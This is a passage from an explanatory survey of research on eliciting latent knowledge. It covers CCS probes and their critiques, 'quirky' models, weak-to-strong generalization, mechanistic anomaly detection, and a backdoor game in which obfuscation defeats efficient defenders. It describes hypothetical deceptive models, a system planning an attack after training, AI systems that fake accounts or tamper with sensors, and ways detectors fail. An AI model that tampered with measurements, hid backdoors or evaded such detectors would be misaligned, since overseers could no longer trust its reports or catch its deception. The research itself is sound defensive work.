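By this argument, the pattern should appear on about 0.004% of time steps, which is less than half the observed rate but forty times the rate expected under independence. To test a new A–B pattern, an algorithm only has to check inside the model whether the five cells appeared and whether their path was clear. The scientists do not have to understand the argument, which matters because an explanation of a large network might be far too long for anyone to read.

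Rare causes also produce the pattern. For instance, an "acorn", a small group of cells that grows in all directions, might set off both sensors at the right times. ARC had originally hoped to search for the simplest argument that covered most of the training cases, which it expected would leave out acorns. Christiano thought this worked better than the earlier penalties on reporters, but not always. ARC therefore looked for any acceptable argument that failed to cover the new case, as in the vault example.

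That search has a loophole. It could take a detail of the new case that was rare in training, such as cell 33,004 being alive, and split the glider argument into one version for cases with this detail and another for cases without it. The second version still covers nearly all the training cases but not the new one, so the algorithm would flag everything. Christiano hoped to close the loophole by fixing one explanation at the start and allowing the search only to remove parts of it. The glider argument does not mention cell 33,004, so no part of it would apply only when that cell is dead.

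If everything worked, including the two-sensor idea, he expected the method to sort A–B patterns roughly as follows.

| What happens on the grid | Does it count as a glider? |
|---|---|
| One glider passes A and another passes B | No |
| A glider passes A and crashes, and a new one forms nearby and reaches B | No |
| A glider hits debris, starts to fall apart, then hits more debris and recovers | Probably not |
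| A machine that produces gliders sends one past A and B | Hopefully yes |
| A machine clears debris out of a glider's path | Hopefully yes |

The cases marked "hopefully" matter most for ELK. A method that rejected them would detect anomalies but could not determine whether a glider was there.

The method gives a result for strawberries that Christiano first thought was a bug. A strawberry that a robot picks in a field counts as a strawberry, but a perfect atomic copy does not, because its colour, seeds and flavour go together for a different reason than they do in ordinary strawberries. He came to think this was right. If he asked an AI system to move him across a room, he would not want it to kill him and put a perfect copy on the other side.

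### Finding the explanations

The plan assumes that developers can find the explanations. In *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, also from December 2022, ARC expected significant progress within six months on defining explanations and on checking whether a new case fits one. It had no comparable intuition about how to find explanations, and called finding them the natural candidate for the plan's main technical risk.

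It did have an argument that the search might be feasible. If the explanation of a behaviour is never larger than the model, then explaining why GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, links "happy" with "smile" would take no more than 175 billion parameters. The explanation would be too long for a person to read, but the method wouldn't require anyone to read it. Developers could search for the explanation while they trained the model, adjusting it slightly whenever the model changed, using about as much computation as the training itself.

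The Game of Life is a counterexample. Its rules fit into perhaps 200 bits, while a correlation between two sensors might depend on a particular pattern of 250 cells. ARC pointed out that such a pattern can matter only if it appears often enough in the model's random grids. A search through random patterns should therefore find it with as much computation as the model spends simulating those grids. ARC's revised conjecture was that finding an explanation takes no more work than finding and running the model. ARC had neither a clear counterexample to this nor a proof, and the Game of Life example covers only patterns that arise by chance.

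A sceptic could say that ARC had just moved the whole difficulty of alignment into "finding explanations". ARC replied that a formal definition of an explanation would at least make this a well-defined search, whereas many alignment problems are hard even to state. If the search failed in the worst case, a precise goal might still help interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside networks. But this reply depends on a formal definition, which ARC did not have in December 2022.

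### Telling two mechanisms apart

A model might also produce the same output in two quite different ways, with no efficient way to tell which one occurred. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* takes its hardest example from a test for prime numbers. The test for a number n raises a smaller number a to the power n and divides the result by n. If n is prime, the remainder is always a. With n = 15 and a = 2, the test divides 32,768 by 15, which leaves a remainder of 8 rather than 2, so 15 is not prime.

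But 561 passes for every a, although it equals 3 × 11 × 17. Mathematicians call such numbers Carmichael numbers. A number n passes for every a if it has no repeated prime factors and p − 1 divides n − 1 for each prime factor p. A prime meets this condition automatically, because its only prime factor is itself. 561 meets it by coincidence, because 2, 10 and 16 all divide 560.

In ARC's analogy, the test is the camera, a prime is a safe diamond, and a Carmichael number is a theft with perfect footage. Carmichael numbers are so rare that random checks would hardly ever find one. An AI system searching for a number with some further property could still find one if that property was rare among primes and common among other numbers. Likewise, a search for plans could lead to tampering if keeping the diamond safe was harder.

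Mathematicians have better tests, including one that also uses smaller powers. Dividing 2²⁸⁰ by 561 leaves 1, but dividing 2¹⁴⁰ by 561 leaves 67. If 561 were prime, the second remainder could only be 1 or 560, so 67 shows that it isn't. By ARC's account, however, nobody could make this distinction until the 1970s, and ARC knew no automatic way to turn the weak test into a strong one. Gradient descent might therefore find the equivalent of the weak test in a predictor without ever finding the equivalent of the strong one.

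For every pair of clearly different mechanisms ARC knew of, there was a known efficient way to tell them apart. But ARC gave only about a 20% chance that a formal version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" was both true and strong enough to rule out tampering. It thought the lack of counterexamples was weak evidence for such a broad claim, especially without a precise definition of "distinct mechanism".

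If the claim is false, other approaches fail along with anomaly detection. No penalty on reporters could work, because gradient descent cannot learn to recognise tampering, even with perfect labels, if no efficient procedure for doing so exists. Studying the network's internals would not supply such a procedure either. ARC accepted that this might not count as a failure of ELK, since in a sense the predictor would not "know" whether it was forecasting a theft, but the owner would still lose the diamond. ARC therefore worked on this question first. It also thought that an argument showing mechanisms could be told apart would more likely than not help show that explanations could be found.

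It also sketched three alternatives. The first was to add so many sensors, and study their weaknesses so thoroughly, that protecting the diamond was easier than faking the footage. ARC disliked relying on this, because the defenders' stronger physical position might then be the only thing holding back the most capable AI systems. The second was to make the sensors just good enough that nobody could fool them by accident. The part of the system that proposed plans would then have to aim at tampering, and developers might be able to detect that even if the predictor showed no sign of it. The third was to assume that a dangerous system understands what it is doing, and to test the assumption by monitoring how hard it is to train the system to answer questions about what is really happening.

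## Reading knowledge out of language models, 2022 to 2024

While ARC was still looking for a definition of an explanation, a group at Berkeley and Peking University tried to read knowledge directly out of language models. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) trained probes to tell true statements from false ones without labels. They described ELK as a similar problem, but ARC had framed it as a worst-case theoretical question, whereas they wanted to make progress on existing models.

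A method that uses no labels avoids copying human labelling mistakes, but it needs another way to identify the truth. Burns and colleagues used logical consistency, since the correct answer to a clear question cannot be both yes and no.

### Contrast-consistent search

Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), works on yes-or-no questions:

1. Write out each question twice, once with each answer, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
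2. Run both texts through the language model and record its activations at the end of each.
3. Subtract the average for all the "Yes" texts from the activations of each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. Otherwise the most obvious difference within a pair would be its last word.
4. Train a linear probe that turns the activations for a text into a probability that the text is true.

The language model itself does not change. Write p⁺ for the probability the probe gives to the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the probability it gives to the "No" text. The loss for one question is

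(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²,

and training lowers the average of this over all the questions. The first term measures consistency and is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by giving 0.5 to every text, so the second term rewards confidence by pushing the smaller probability towards 0. For the question about cats, some possible probes would score as follows.

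| p⁺ ("Yes" is true) | p⁻ ("No" is true) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

The probe in the second row gives the wrong answer on whether cats are mammals, yet its loss is as low as that of the probe in the first, so the loss can't be used to distinguish a probe for truth from a probe for falsehood. To measure accuracy, Burns and colleagues scored each probe's answers to the test questions both as given and reversed, and kept the better score. This uses only one bit of information from the labels, but it also prevents any probe from scoring below 50%.

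"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested CCS on six models and ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics, story endings and common-sense questions. The averages exclude one model that had already been trained on nine of the datasets. For the other five, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, after a correction for their tendency to favour one answer, and a probe trained on the correct labels reached 83.7%. CCS was also about half as sensitive to the wording of the prompt. Most of the four-point gain came from one model, T5, which rose from 58.8% to 71.5%. RoBERTa did slightly worse with CCS.

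For ELK, the important case is a model that gives a wrong answer despite having the right one. Burns and colleagues tried to produce this by putting wrongly answered questions before each real one, hoping that the models would continue the pattern. Most of the models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy when asked directly fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS on the same model rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. This looks like knowledge that the model had but did not report. However, the researchers noticed that correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the models' behaviour, so UnifiedQA may have become worse at answering simply because the added text was unfamiliar.

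A probe trained on one kind of task usually worked on others too. Probes trained only on product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across the datasets, which suggests that the models use some common feature related to truth for quite different questions.

### Burns's case for scaling up

Burns argued that this approach might still work on models that know far more than people do. Human feedback fails once people can no longer judge the answers, but CCS does not require anyone to be able to answer the question. Success on ordinary questions would therefore be some evidence that CCS would also work on harder ones.

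The argument requires that the model represent whether a statement is true even when no human knows. Burns thought the model probably would, or that developers could easily make it do so. For example, a model reading a list of extremely hard questions, all answered correctly, will predict the next answer better if it registers that the answers so far have been true.

A model trained on human writing will also represent what people would say, and people's beliefs can be just as consistent as the truth. CCS might therefore find a human simulator. Burns expected a model to have only a few such "truth-like" features, which would let researchers find them all and pick the right one with just a few more bits of information. For example, they could test the features on questions too hard for any person. The feature for human opinion should give probabilities near 50%, while the feature for the model's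 own belief should give probabilities near 0% or 100%.

That test would work for questions people know they cannot answer, but not for the stolen diamond, because a person watching perfectly faked footage would be wrongly confident that the diamond was still there.

Christiano agreed that if a model represents truth very simply, for instance as a single direction in its activations, an honest reporter would be much simpler than nearly any of the dishonest ones in ARC's report. He gave better than even odds that this would hold for some time beyond human level. But he thought a method that used labels and penalised complexity should then work too, so the main question was how simply models represent truth, and leaving out the labels mattered less.

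### Other features that fit

Fabien Roger published the first careful re-examination, *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, in March 2023. It reports that probes with random weights, given the same choice of two readings, averaged 75% accuracy on some of the easier datasets. CCS did better than these random probes, but 50% had been too low a baseline.

Roger also ran CCS repeatedly, each time requiring the new probe's direction to be at right angles to all the earlier ones. On UnifiedQA, the first probe was 92% accurate and the second 91%, and the probes were still nearly as accurate after twenty rounds. Combinations of these directions often worked too. Picking out the model's belief would therefore take at least 20 bits, enough to choose among about a million candidates. One of the inventors of CCS replied that the twenty probes might all label the same statements true,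 in which case a developer could use any of them. But if the probes differed on a question, the developer would need to know which one to trust.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that the CCS loss does not favour knowledge over any other yes-or-no property of the questions. Take any such property, such as whether the question has an even number of letters, and let h be 1 if the question has it and 0 if it does not. A probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h has a consistency term of (h − h)² = 0. Its confidence term is also 0, because one of the two probabilities is always 0. The probe therefore gets a perfect score without learning whether any answer is true.

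A second theorem covers probes that are less than certain. Any probe can be changed to give any chosen set of answers by replacing both of its probabilities with one minus their value wherever it disagrees with those answers. This leaves the consistency term unchanged. It also leaves the confidence term unchanged if the loss treats probabilities near 0 and near 1 alike, a correction that Farquhar and colleagues made to the original formula. The new probe therefore has the same loss as the original.

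The theorems do not show that training will find such a probe, or even that a linear probe could compute the property. That depends on which features stand out in the activations, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments on three models, the largest of which was Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters.

In the first experiment, they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to film reviews, using the same word in both texts of a pair. CCS and two standard methods of grouping data without labels had all identified the reviewers' opinions well in the original reviews, but their accuracy fell to 50% with the added words. The two standard methods sorted the reviews by the random word instead, as did many of the CCS probes, some of them perfectly. The feature a CCS probe found depended on its random starting weights.

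The next experiment replaced "Banana" with a stated opinion, which is more likely to appear in real text. The prompt included a sentence such as "Alice thinks it is positive", with the opinion again chosen at random. The probes mostly learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment of the review. In a model trained to follow instructions, the effect was as clear only when the prompt repeated Alice's opinion several times. The researchers could not be sure that the probes were tracking Alice's belief, because the probes may only have been detecting whether two words in the prompt matched.

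A third experiment included a few worked examples in which Alice sorted short texts by topic, but no opinion about the text being classified. She always mislabeled texts about companies because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half the CCS probes gave the wrong answer that Alice would have given, though they still did well on every other topic. The two standard methods mostly gave the right answer. Of the experiments, this is the closest to ELK, because those CCS probes were in effect simulating a particular person.

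The wording of the prompt also affected the probes' accuracy when it should not have. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, telling Chinchilla to interpret each question literally made the probes more accurate, although the instruction does not change what the model knows. The effect was less consistent in the other models.

Farquhar and colleagues also doubted Burns's hope that there would be only a few truth-like features. Representing what various political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text, and each of these sets of beliefs can be consistent. In *Discussion* (2023), a post that accompanied the paper, members of the team were more than 95% confident that CCS was unlikely to help directly with alignment, and 70% confident of the same for the wider class of consistency-based methods.

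The critique has held up. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), an attempt to improve the method, accepts that the most prominent feature left after removing the difference between "Yes" and "No" may not be knowledge. The consistency loss also seems to have contributed little. In the 2022 paper, simply finding the direction in which the two texts of a pair differed most gave 70.1% accuracy, against 71.2% for CCS. Most of the method's performance came from using paired texts, which researchers still do.

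Probes trained on correct labels worked well in all of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, including those where CCS followed Alice's opinion, so the information was in the activations. The difficulty was finding it without already knowing the answers.

### Models with a quirk

To test ELK methods, researchers need a model that knows the right answer but gives a wrong one, and they need to be able to tell the two apart. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built such models in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. The project came from EleutherAI, a research group known for its open language models, and the University of Washington.

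The researchers trained each model to answer correctly if the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt, and to make a particular kind of mistake if the name was "Bob". On addition problems, for instance, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he agrees that 12 + 34 = 56. When asked about capital cities, Bob picks the region's most populous city. Training eight base models on each of 12 datasets produced 96 "quirky" models.

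The researchers then trained probes only on Alice's questions from the easiest quarter of each dataset and tested them on Bob's questions from the hardest quarter. Similarly, a developer would have reliable labels only for cases that people understand. A probe might learn to detect whether a statement is true or whether the model is about to say it is true. The two are the same for Alice but differ for Bob, much as the direct translator and human simulator give different answers only when the footage is fake.

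The score for a probe was the chance that it would rate a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5. A probe trained to predict Bob's answers set the floor, at 0.53, and one trained on the truth in Alice's prompts set the ceiling, at 0.87. The best method for transferring from Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones scored 0.79. The share of the gap that it recovered was therefore

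(0.79 − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53),

or about 75%. If the questions did not also get harder, the best method recovered 89%.

Probes on the middle layers usually kept tracking the truth when Alice changed to Bob, but probes on later layers sometimes switched to Bob's answers, presumably because the model was by then computing its output. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer at which a probe was nearly as accurate on Alice's questions as at its best layer. A developer could find this layer without any labels for Bob.

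CCS recovered only 54% of the gap when it trained on Alice's easy questions. Because it needs no labels, it could also train on everything, including Bob's hard questions. This should have been its main advantage, but its score fell to 15%. However, CCS probes that worked well for Alice nearly always worked for Bob too, which made them more predictable than probes trained with labels. Mallen and colleagues hoped that somebody could build this tendency into a method that uses labels.

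They trained most of their models with a method that changes the weights only slightly, which may have left the original knowledge unusually easy to find. When they retrained the models in full, the best probe's share fell from 76% to 69% on the models they compared. The drop was modest, but a model trained from the start to give Bob's answers might not represent the truth separately at all.

The same paper also used the quirky models to test anomaly detection, and they became a standard test bed. *Split Personality Training* (2026), which trains a second persona within a model to report on the first, cites both CCS and the quirky models as evidence that activations can hold the right answer when the output is wrong. The quirky models are the better evidence because the cause of Bob's wrong answers is known. The transfer from easy questions to hard ones looks less dependable than it did in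 2023. Canavan and colleagues tested methods that rely on this transfer, as well as unsupervised methods, on three more realistic challenges. No method did well reliably, even when they combined the two approaches.

### Weak supervisors and strong students

OpenAI, which Burns had by then joined, took up the problem in December 2023 by replacing the human with a small model. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained a weak model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much stronger model on those labels, mistakes included. The strong model might learn to predict the weak one's answers, which the paper compares to ARC's human simulator, or the labels might bring out what the strong model already knew. On language tasks, a version of GPT-4 with the smallest supervisor recovered about 25% of the performance gap between the weak model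 and a strong one trained on correct answers. Adding a loss term that reinforced the strong model's own confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%. Without such help, strong models typically recovered only about 10% of the gap when predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer, the task closest to alignment.

With long enough training, strong models did start to copy their supervisors' mistakes. This is consistent with later theory. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the student's performance that depend mainly on the weak model and the training objective, and warns against training too long on weak labels. But in OpenAI's experiments, larger students copied fewer of the mistakes than smaller ones did. The researchers thought this might make their results too optimistic, because GPT-4 had never been trained to imitate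 small language models, whereas a future system trained on human writing will have had a great deal of training in imitating people.

### Short of the worst case

ARC wanted a method that would give honest answers however the predictor worked internally, even to questions that no person can answer. None of these experiments includes such questions, because the researchers needed to know the right answers to score their results. On film reviews or sums, an honest report of what the model knows and a good simulation of a well-informed person would nearly always agree. The quirky models separate the truth from what the model says, but not from what a competent person would say. A probe that had learned to simulate such a person could answer all of Bob's questions correctly and still give the wrong answer when the photograph is in front of the camera.

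OpenAI's set-up separates the truth from the supervisor's opinion. But its strong models had probably seen many of the tasks, or similar ones, in text written by people who knew the answers. The researchers expected that knowledge a system had worked out for itself would be harder to elicit.

The experiments also did not test cases where human and machine concepts differ. CCS can succeed only if some direction in the activations separates true statements from false ones, and Mallen and colleagues tried only linear probes. In ARC's hard cases, "the diamond is in the room" may correspond to a complicated function of the whole network, which a linear probe could not represent.

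ARC's standard for success was also stricter, since a single plainly dishonest answer counts as a failure. A probe that ranks a true statement above a false one 79% of the time gets many cases wrong, and the SmartVault's search for high-scoring plans could easily select one the probe misjudges. OpenAI's researchers listed testing under this kind of pressure as future work. Mallen and colleagues had a more modest use in mind and considered a probe useful if its mistakes differed from those of the people and models it was checking.

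Finally, no model in these studies was trying to hide anything. Burns and colleagues wrote in 2022 that they knew of no way to test CCS on a model that was actively lying, and Bob's mistakes are only a learned response to a name. Researchers later trained models to keep secrets, starting with simple cases. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) studies one such case, a model that gives hints about a word but never says it.

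## Testing anomaly detection, 2023 to 2026

Christiano's plan for mechanistic anomaly detection needed formal explanations of a model's behaviour, which nobody could yet produce. Other researchers tested whether cruder measurements could already detect when a model had a new reason for its output. Erik Jenner, in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, describes the usual test, which needs a model, a set of trusted inputs on which the model is assumed to work normally, and a set of untrusted inputs. A detector learns what the model's internals look like on the trusted inputs, then scores each untrusted input by how unusual the internals look. The detector may use the untrusted inputs in advance, but without labels showing which ones are abnormal, since developers who had those labels could train an ordinary classifier.

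Jenner acknowledged that there was no accepted definition of an anomalous mechanism, and that finding one was arguably the biggest part of the problem. Experimenters therefore chose cases where the reasons for a model's output intuitively seem different. One commenter suggested using strings of odd characters that make a language model answer "170" to any sum. If the right answer is 170, the model gives the same output with or without the string, presumably for different reasons. One reply was that when the answer is correct, it is hard to know how much the abnormal mechanism contributes to it.

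### New situations and new reasons

In July 2023 Mark Xu explained ARC's version of anomaly detection on the podcast AXRP. He compared it to a factory that rejects any widget whose measurements are far from the average, without knowing what faults to expect. ARC wanted to do the same with an AI system's reasoning.

Suppose a system checks the date every day and plans to attack people on day 50, but its training covers only the first 40 days. Any explanation of its good behaviour in training must include that the check "is it before day 50?" always returned yes. On day 50 it returns no, so the explanation fails and the detector raises an alarm, even if it cannot identify what the system is about to do. But a harmless system that had only seen dates before 2024 might set off the same alarm on 1 January 2024.

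Xu thought such false alarms were manageable if new cases came from the same source as the training cases. After a million harmless examples, something completely new should turn up only about once in a million cases, and developers can make this rarer by collecting more examples. The problem is harder when the world has changed, as when the SmartVault uses a new kind of trap to stop a thief. In the interview's example, the devil appears, and a SmartVault that has always protected the diamond by building walls has to beat him at chess.

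ARC suggested adding a second sensor to let the diamond stay in the room for any reason, as long as it appeared on camera for the normal reason. Xu said the main risk was that this distinction might not make sense. The host, Daniel Filan, had a related worry that if "the same kind of reasoning" is broad enough to cover both walls and chess, it may also cover a system that always behaves well until it can take over.

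*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, turned the vault into a practical test. One of its four datasets consists of short Python programs in which a robber may remove a diamond from a vault and alter the code that reports what is inside. Another contains stories about AI systems that must earn a profit. In some, the AI fakes the accounts. In others, it really earns the money, but through hacking or forgery, so that a detector cannot succeed by flagging anything that sounds suspicious. The researchers' techniques beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but fell short of the best possible performance.

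### More names for Alice and Bob

EleutherAI tested anomaly detectors on its quirky models, which answer correctly for "Alice" and follow a faulty rule for "Bob". A detector's score was the chance that it would rate a random Bob question as more unusual than a random Alice question, so guessing would score 0.5. In the original experiments a simple detector averaged 0.95, but it could have done so by detecting that the name "Alice" was missing. EleutherAI therefore retrained the models with sets of Alice-like and Bob-like names. The trusted data used four Alice-like names and only easy questions, while the test data used hard questions and twelve new names of each kind.

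This is a better test because Alice's questions are now unfamiliar too. A detector that reacted equally to any new name or harder question would flag Alice as often as Bob and score about 0.5. On nearly every dataset, the extra names made detection harder or left it unchanged.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, compared many detectors on two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. One of the simplest measures how far a question's activations x are from the trusted average μ, using the Mahalanobis distance d:

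d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

Here Σ describes how much each activation varies and which ones vary together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two activations each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that their correlation is 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are the same straight-line distance from the average. But the first has a Mahalanobis distance of about 2.1 and the second about 8.9, because in the second point one activation is high while the other is low.

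Other detectors used attribution patching, which estimates how much the model's answer would change if part of its internal state were replaced, for instance by that part's average value. This is closer to Christiano's idea because it measures how the activations affect the answer as well as their values.

The results varied greatly by task and model. The table gives the average score across detectors, with the best detector's score in brackets. A developer would need labels to know which detector was best.

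| Task | Mistral | Llama | Did Llama learn to answer differently for Bob? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 (1.00) | 0.93 (1.00) | Yes |
| Multiplication | 0.89 (1.00) | 0.92 (1.00) | Yes |
| City populations | 0.91 (0.99) | 0.49 (0.58) | Yes |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 (0.76) | 0.53 (0.74) | Yes |
| Which hemisphere a city is in | 0.80 (0.95) | 0.52 (0.58) | No |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.74 (0.96) | 0.53 (0.56) | No |
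| Science questions | 0.52 (0.64) | 0.42 (0.57) | No |

The last three Llama results provide little evidence about the detectors, because there was no reliable change in behaviour to find. The science questions were also badly unbalanced, with the answer "true" for over 99% of the easy ones and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones. The detectors failed most clearly on city populations, where they did no better than chance on average even though Llama had learned to treat Bob differently. EleutherAI concluded that a model could develop abnormal behaviour of practical importance that EleutherAI's methods would not reliably detect, and gave the work a lower priority.

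Detectors did better when they had access to the whole unlabelled test set first. On Mistral, the best of these averaged 0.94, while the best detector that scored each question as it arrived averaged about 0.87 in EleutherAI's first round of tests. Analysing a whole batch is reasonable if developers can tolerate a few failures and learn from them, but it does not help if the first failure is catastrophic.

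Most of the variation in the scores came from how far apart the average activations for Alice and Bob were, relative to the total variance. Johnston and colleagues measured this by dividing the squared distance between the two averages by the total variance. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. Detectors that used activations in quite different ways also tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks. Results from detectors based on attribution patching were less correlated with the rest, and these detectors sometimes did modestly better than chance where the others failed. But EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* reports that none of these mechanistic methods consistently beat methods that use only activations.

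The high scores on arithmetic therefore show only that the model's internal state differs for Bob, not that the detector has found a different way of working out the answer. To behave as trained, the model must distinguish Alice-like names from Bob-like ones, and a detector could pick up that signal alone. Most detectors did slightly better on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer. On Mistral, for example, the Mahalanobis detector scored 0.83 on these questions and 0.79 on those where the two disagree. Mechanistic anomaly detection should catch Bob even when his faulty rule gives the right answer, but a detector that only recognized Bob-like names would catch him too.

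### A game with backdoors

ARC approached the problem through proofs. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied backdoors, hidden changes that make a model behave differently when it meets a secret trigger. They defined a game between an attacker and a defender:

1. The attacker chooses a source of inputs and a function f that answers yes or no to each input.
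2. Chance picks one input from that source as the trigger.
3. The attacker builds a second function, f*, which gives a different answer from f on the trigger and differs from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each half the time, and has to say which.

The defender can read the function's complete description and run it on other inputs, but does not see the other function. It is essential that the trigger is picked at random, and only after the attacker has chosen f. Suppose every allowed function returns yes on exactly one input. An attacker who knew the trigger in advance could choose an f that returns yes on the trigger and an f* that returns yes on some other random input. In both cases, the defender would almost always see a function that returns yes on one random input and no on the input it was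 given, so it could not tell the two cases apart.

With unlimited computing time, whether the defender can win depends on how flexible the allowed functions are. The standard measure of this flexibility is the VC dimension, d, the largest number of inputs to which these functions can give every possible combination of answers. The defender can win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/d.

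Suppose d is 100 and the attacker can change at most one answer in a million. The defender runs the function on about 200,000 random inputs and uses the results to predict its answer to the suspect input. At most about a fifth of such samples will include an altered answer. The defender repeats this with new samples, takes the majority prediction, and flags the input if that prediction differs from the function's actual answer. With enough repeats, the defender wins at least 99.8% of games. The method fails if the attacker can change as many as one answer in d, because the attacker can then use d inputs whose answers are unrelated and change one, and the other answers will give no evidence of the change.

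The general version of this defence takes exponential time. But if an efficient algorithm can learn the functions from examples, the defender can use it to finish in a reasonable time.

No efficient defence works for all circuits of reasonable size, if some widely used cryptographic assumptions hold. The proof uses indistinguishability obfuscation, a technique for scrambling programs that ARC had cited in its prize contest. The attacker starts with a function whose answers look random but depend on a secret key. To build f*, the attacker alters the key so that it still gives the right answer everywhere except at the trigger, and reveals nothing about the right answer there. The attacker then hard-codes a wrong answer for the trigger and scrambles the whole program. An efficient defender can do barely better than random guessing. A detector that works in the worst case therefore needs more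 information than the finished program and one suspicious input.

### Looking at how the answer arises

A much faster defence exists for decision trees. A decision tree reads one bit of the input at a time, follows the branch that matches the bit's value, and produces its output when it reaches a leaf. The defender counts how many bits the tree reads and flags the input if there are too many.

In a decision tree with 1,000 leaves, a random string of bits will need 20 or more questions less than 0.1% of the time. If the trigger needed fewer than 20 questions in both the original and the altered tree, the two trees would disagree on every input that gives the same replies to those questions, which is at least one input in 2³⁸. An attacker who has to change a smaller share of answers than that must therefore put the trigger at least 20 questions deep in one of the trees. That tree will almost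 certainly be the altered one, because the attacker chose the original without knowing the random trigger.

Christiano and colleagues called this defence "mechanistic" because it uses how the function computes its answer, without running it on any other input. They had few other examples of such defences. Thomas Read found a logical formula that defeats one possible defence, which checks whether any AND or OR gate receives an unusual combination of inputs. The formula's backdoor responds to only one input out of 2ⁿ, yet every gate receives each combination at least an eighth of the time, so each step looks ordinary even when the backdoor is triggered. The researchers suggested that rewriting the formula before checking it could expose the rare condition.

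The researchers studied backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment. The original function f stands for a fully cooperative model, f* for a deceptive one, and the trigger for a situation, rare in training, in which the deceptive model stops cooperating. They noted that the analogy is flawed because the attacker in the game must work with a random trigger, but a deceptive model has no such restriction, and its bad behaviour would arise from its architecture and training data. A defence that relearns the function from examples is therefore suspect, since a similar learning process would have produced the deception. The researchers had more hope for a defence that could identify the mechanism by which a model detects that it is in training.

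They thought ordinary training was unlikely to produce cryptographic scrambling, but could easily produce a network that was obscure in a looser sense. Developers have one advantage over the defender in the game, because they can examine the whole training process. In the proof about circuits, anyone with the original key could easily detect the trigger.

### Comparing the effects of small changes

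EleutherAI later added random noise to a model's weights to see whether abnormal behaviour was more fragile than normal behaviour. On the quirky Llama models, treating the more fragile answers as suspicious scored 0.38, worse than guessing. A second version compared the effects of particular weight changes with their effects on trusted data, but scored only 0.57.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) used altered weights differently and got much better results. Its method makes many slightly altered copies of a model and records how well each copy does on a set of trusted examples. It also records how strongly each copy still supports the original model's answer to the suspect input, so it needs no correct label for that input. If the suspect answer depends on the same mechanisms as the trusted ones, the same alterations should damage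 both. The usual score is the average correlation between the two records, and a low correlation counts as a warning.

The method scored at least 0.98 on several kinds of backdoor in language models, even when the attacker had disguised the activations to defeat other detectors. On image models, it averaged 0.93 across seven attacks and four datasets, compared with 0.83 for the best earlier defence. Keenan and colleagues argue that the method works because a hidden backdoor must rely on weight changes that barely affect normal performance, since ordinary tests would otherwise reveal it. This argument is weaker for a deceptive model, which might use the same knowledge and skills for its bad behaviour as for its normal work.

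This is the best experimental evidence so far that a detector can pick up differences in how a model reaches its answer, because the method compares what the answers depend on rather than using the activations directly. But in early tests it also flagged images that were merely unlike the trusted ones. Keenan and colleagues count these flags as successes, but for the SmartVault's owner they could be false alarms, as in the game of chess with the devil. When the researchers compared one image model's inputs with each other, the unfamiliar images, the backdoored images and images altered to fool the model formed separate groups. A detector might therefore separate harmless novelty from tampering, but its owner would still have to find out which group was which.

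## ARC's theory of explanations, 2023 to early 2025

ARC spent 2023 and 2024 looking for a formal definition of an explanation. In October 2024 it published a map of its research that shows how much of the work depended on finding one.

The goal at the top of the map is to build AI systems that try to do what their operators want. ELK and robustness are below it. Robustness here means that a system keeps trying to do what people want in situations unlike its training, so a deceptively aligned model would not be robust. ARC hoped to use heuristic explanations for both problems. For ELK, an explanation would help distinguish a normal reason for an output from an abnormal one, as in mechanistic anomaly detection. For robustness, it would help developers estimate how often a model might do something catastrophic, even if no test had caught it. ARC calls this low probability estimation.

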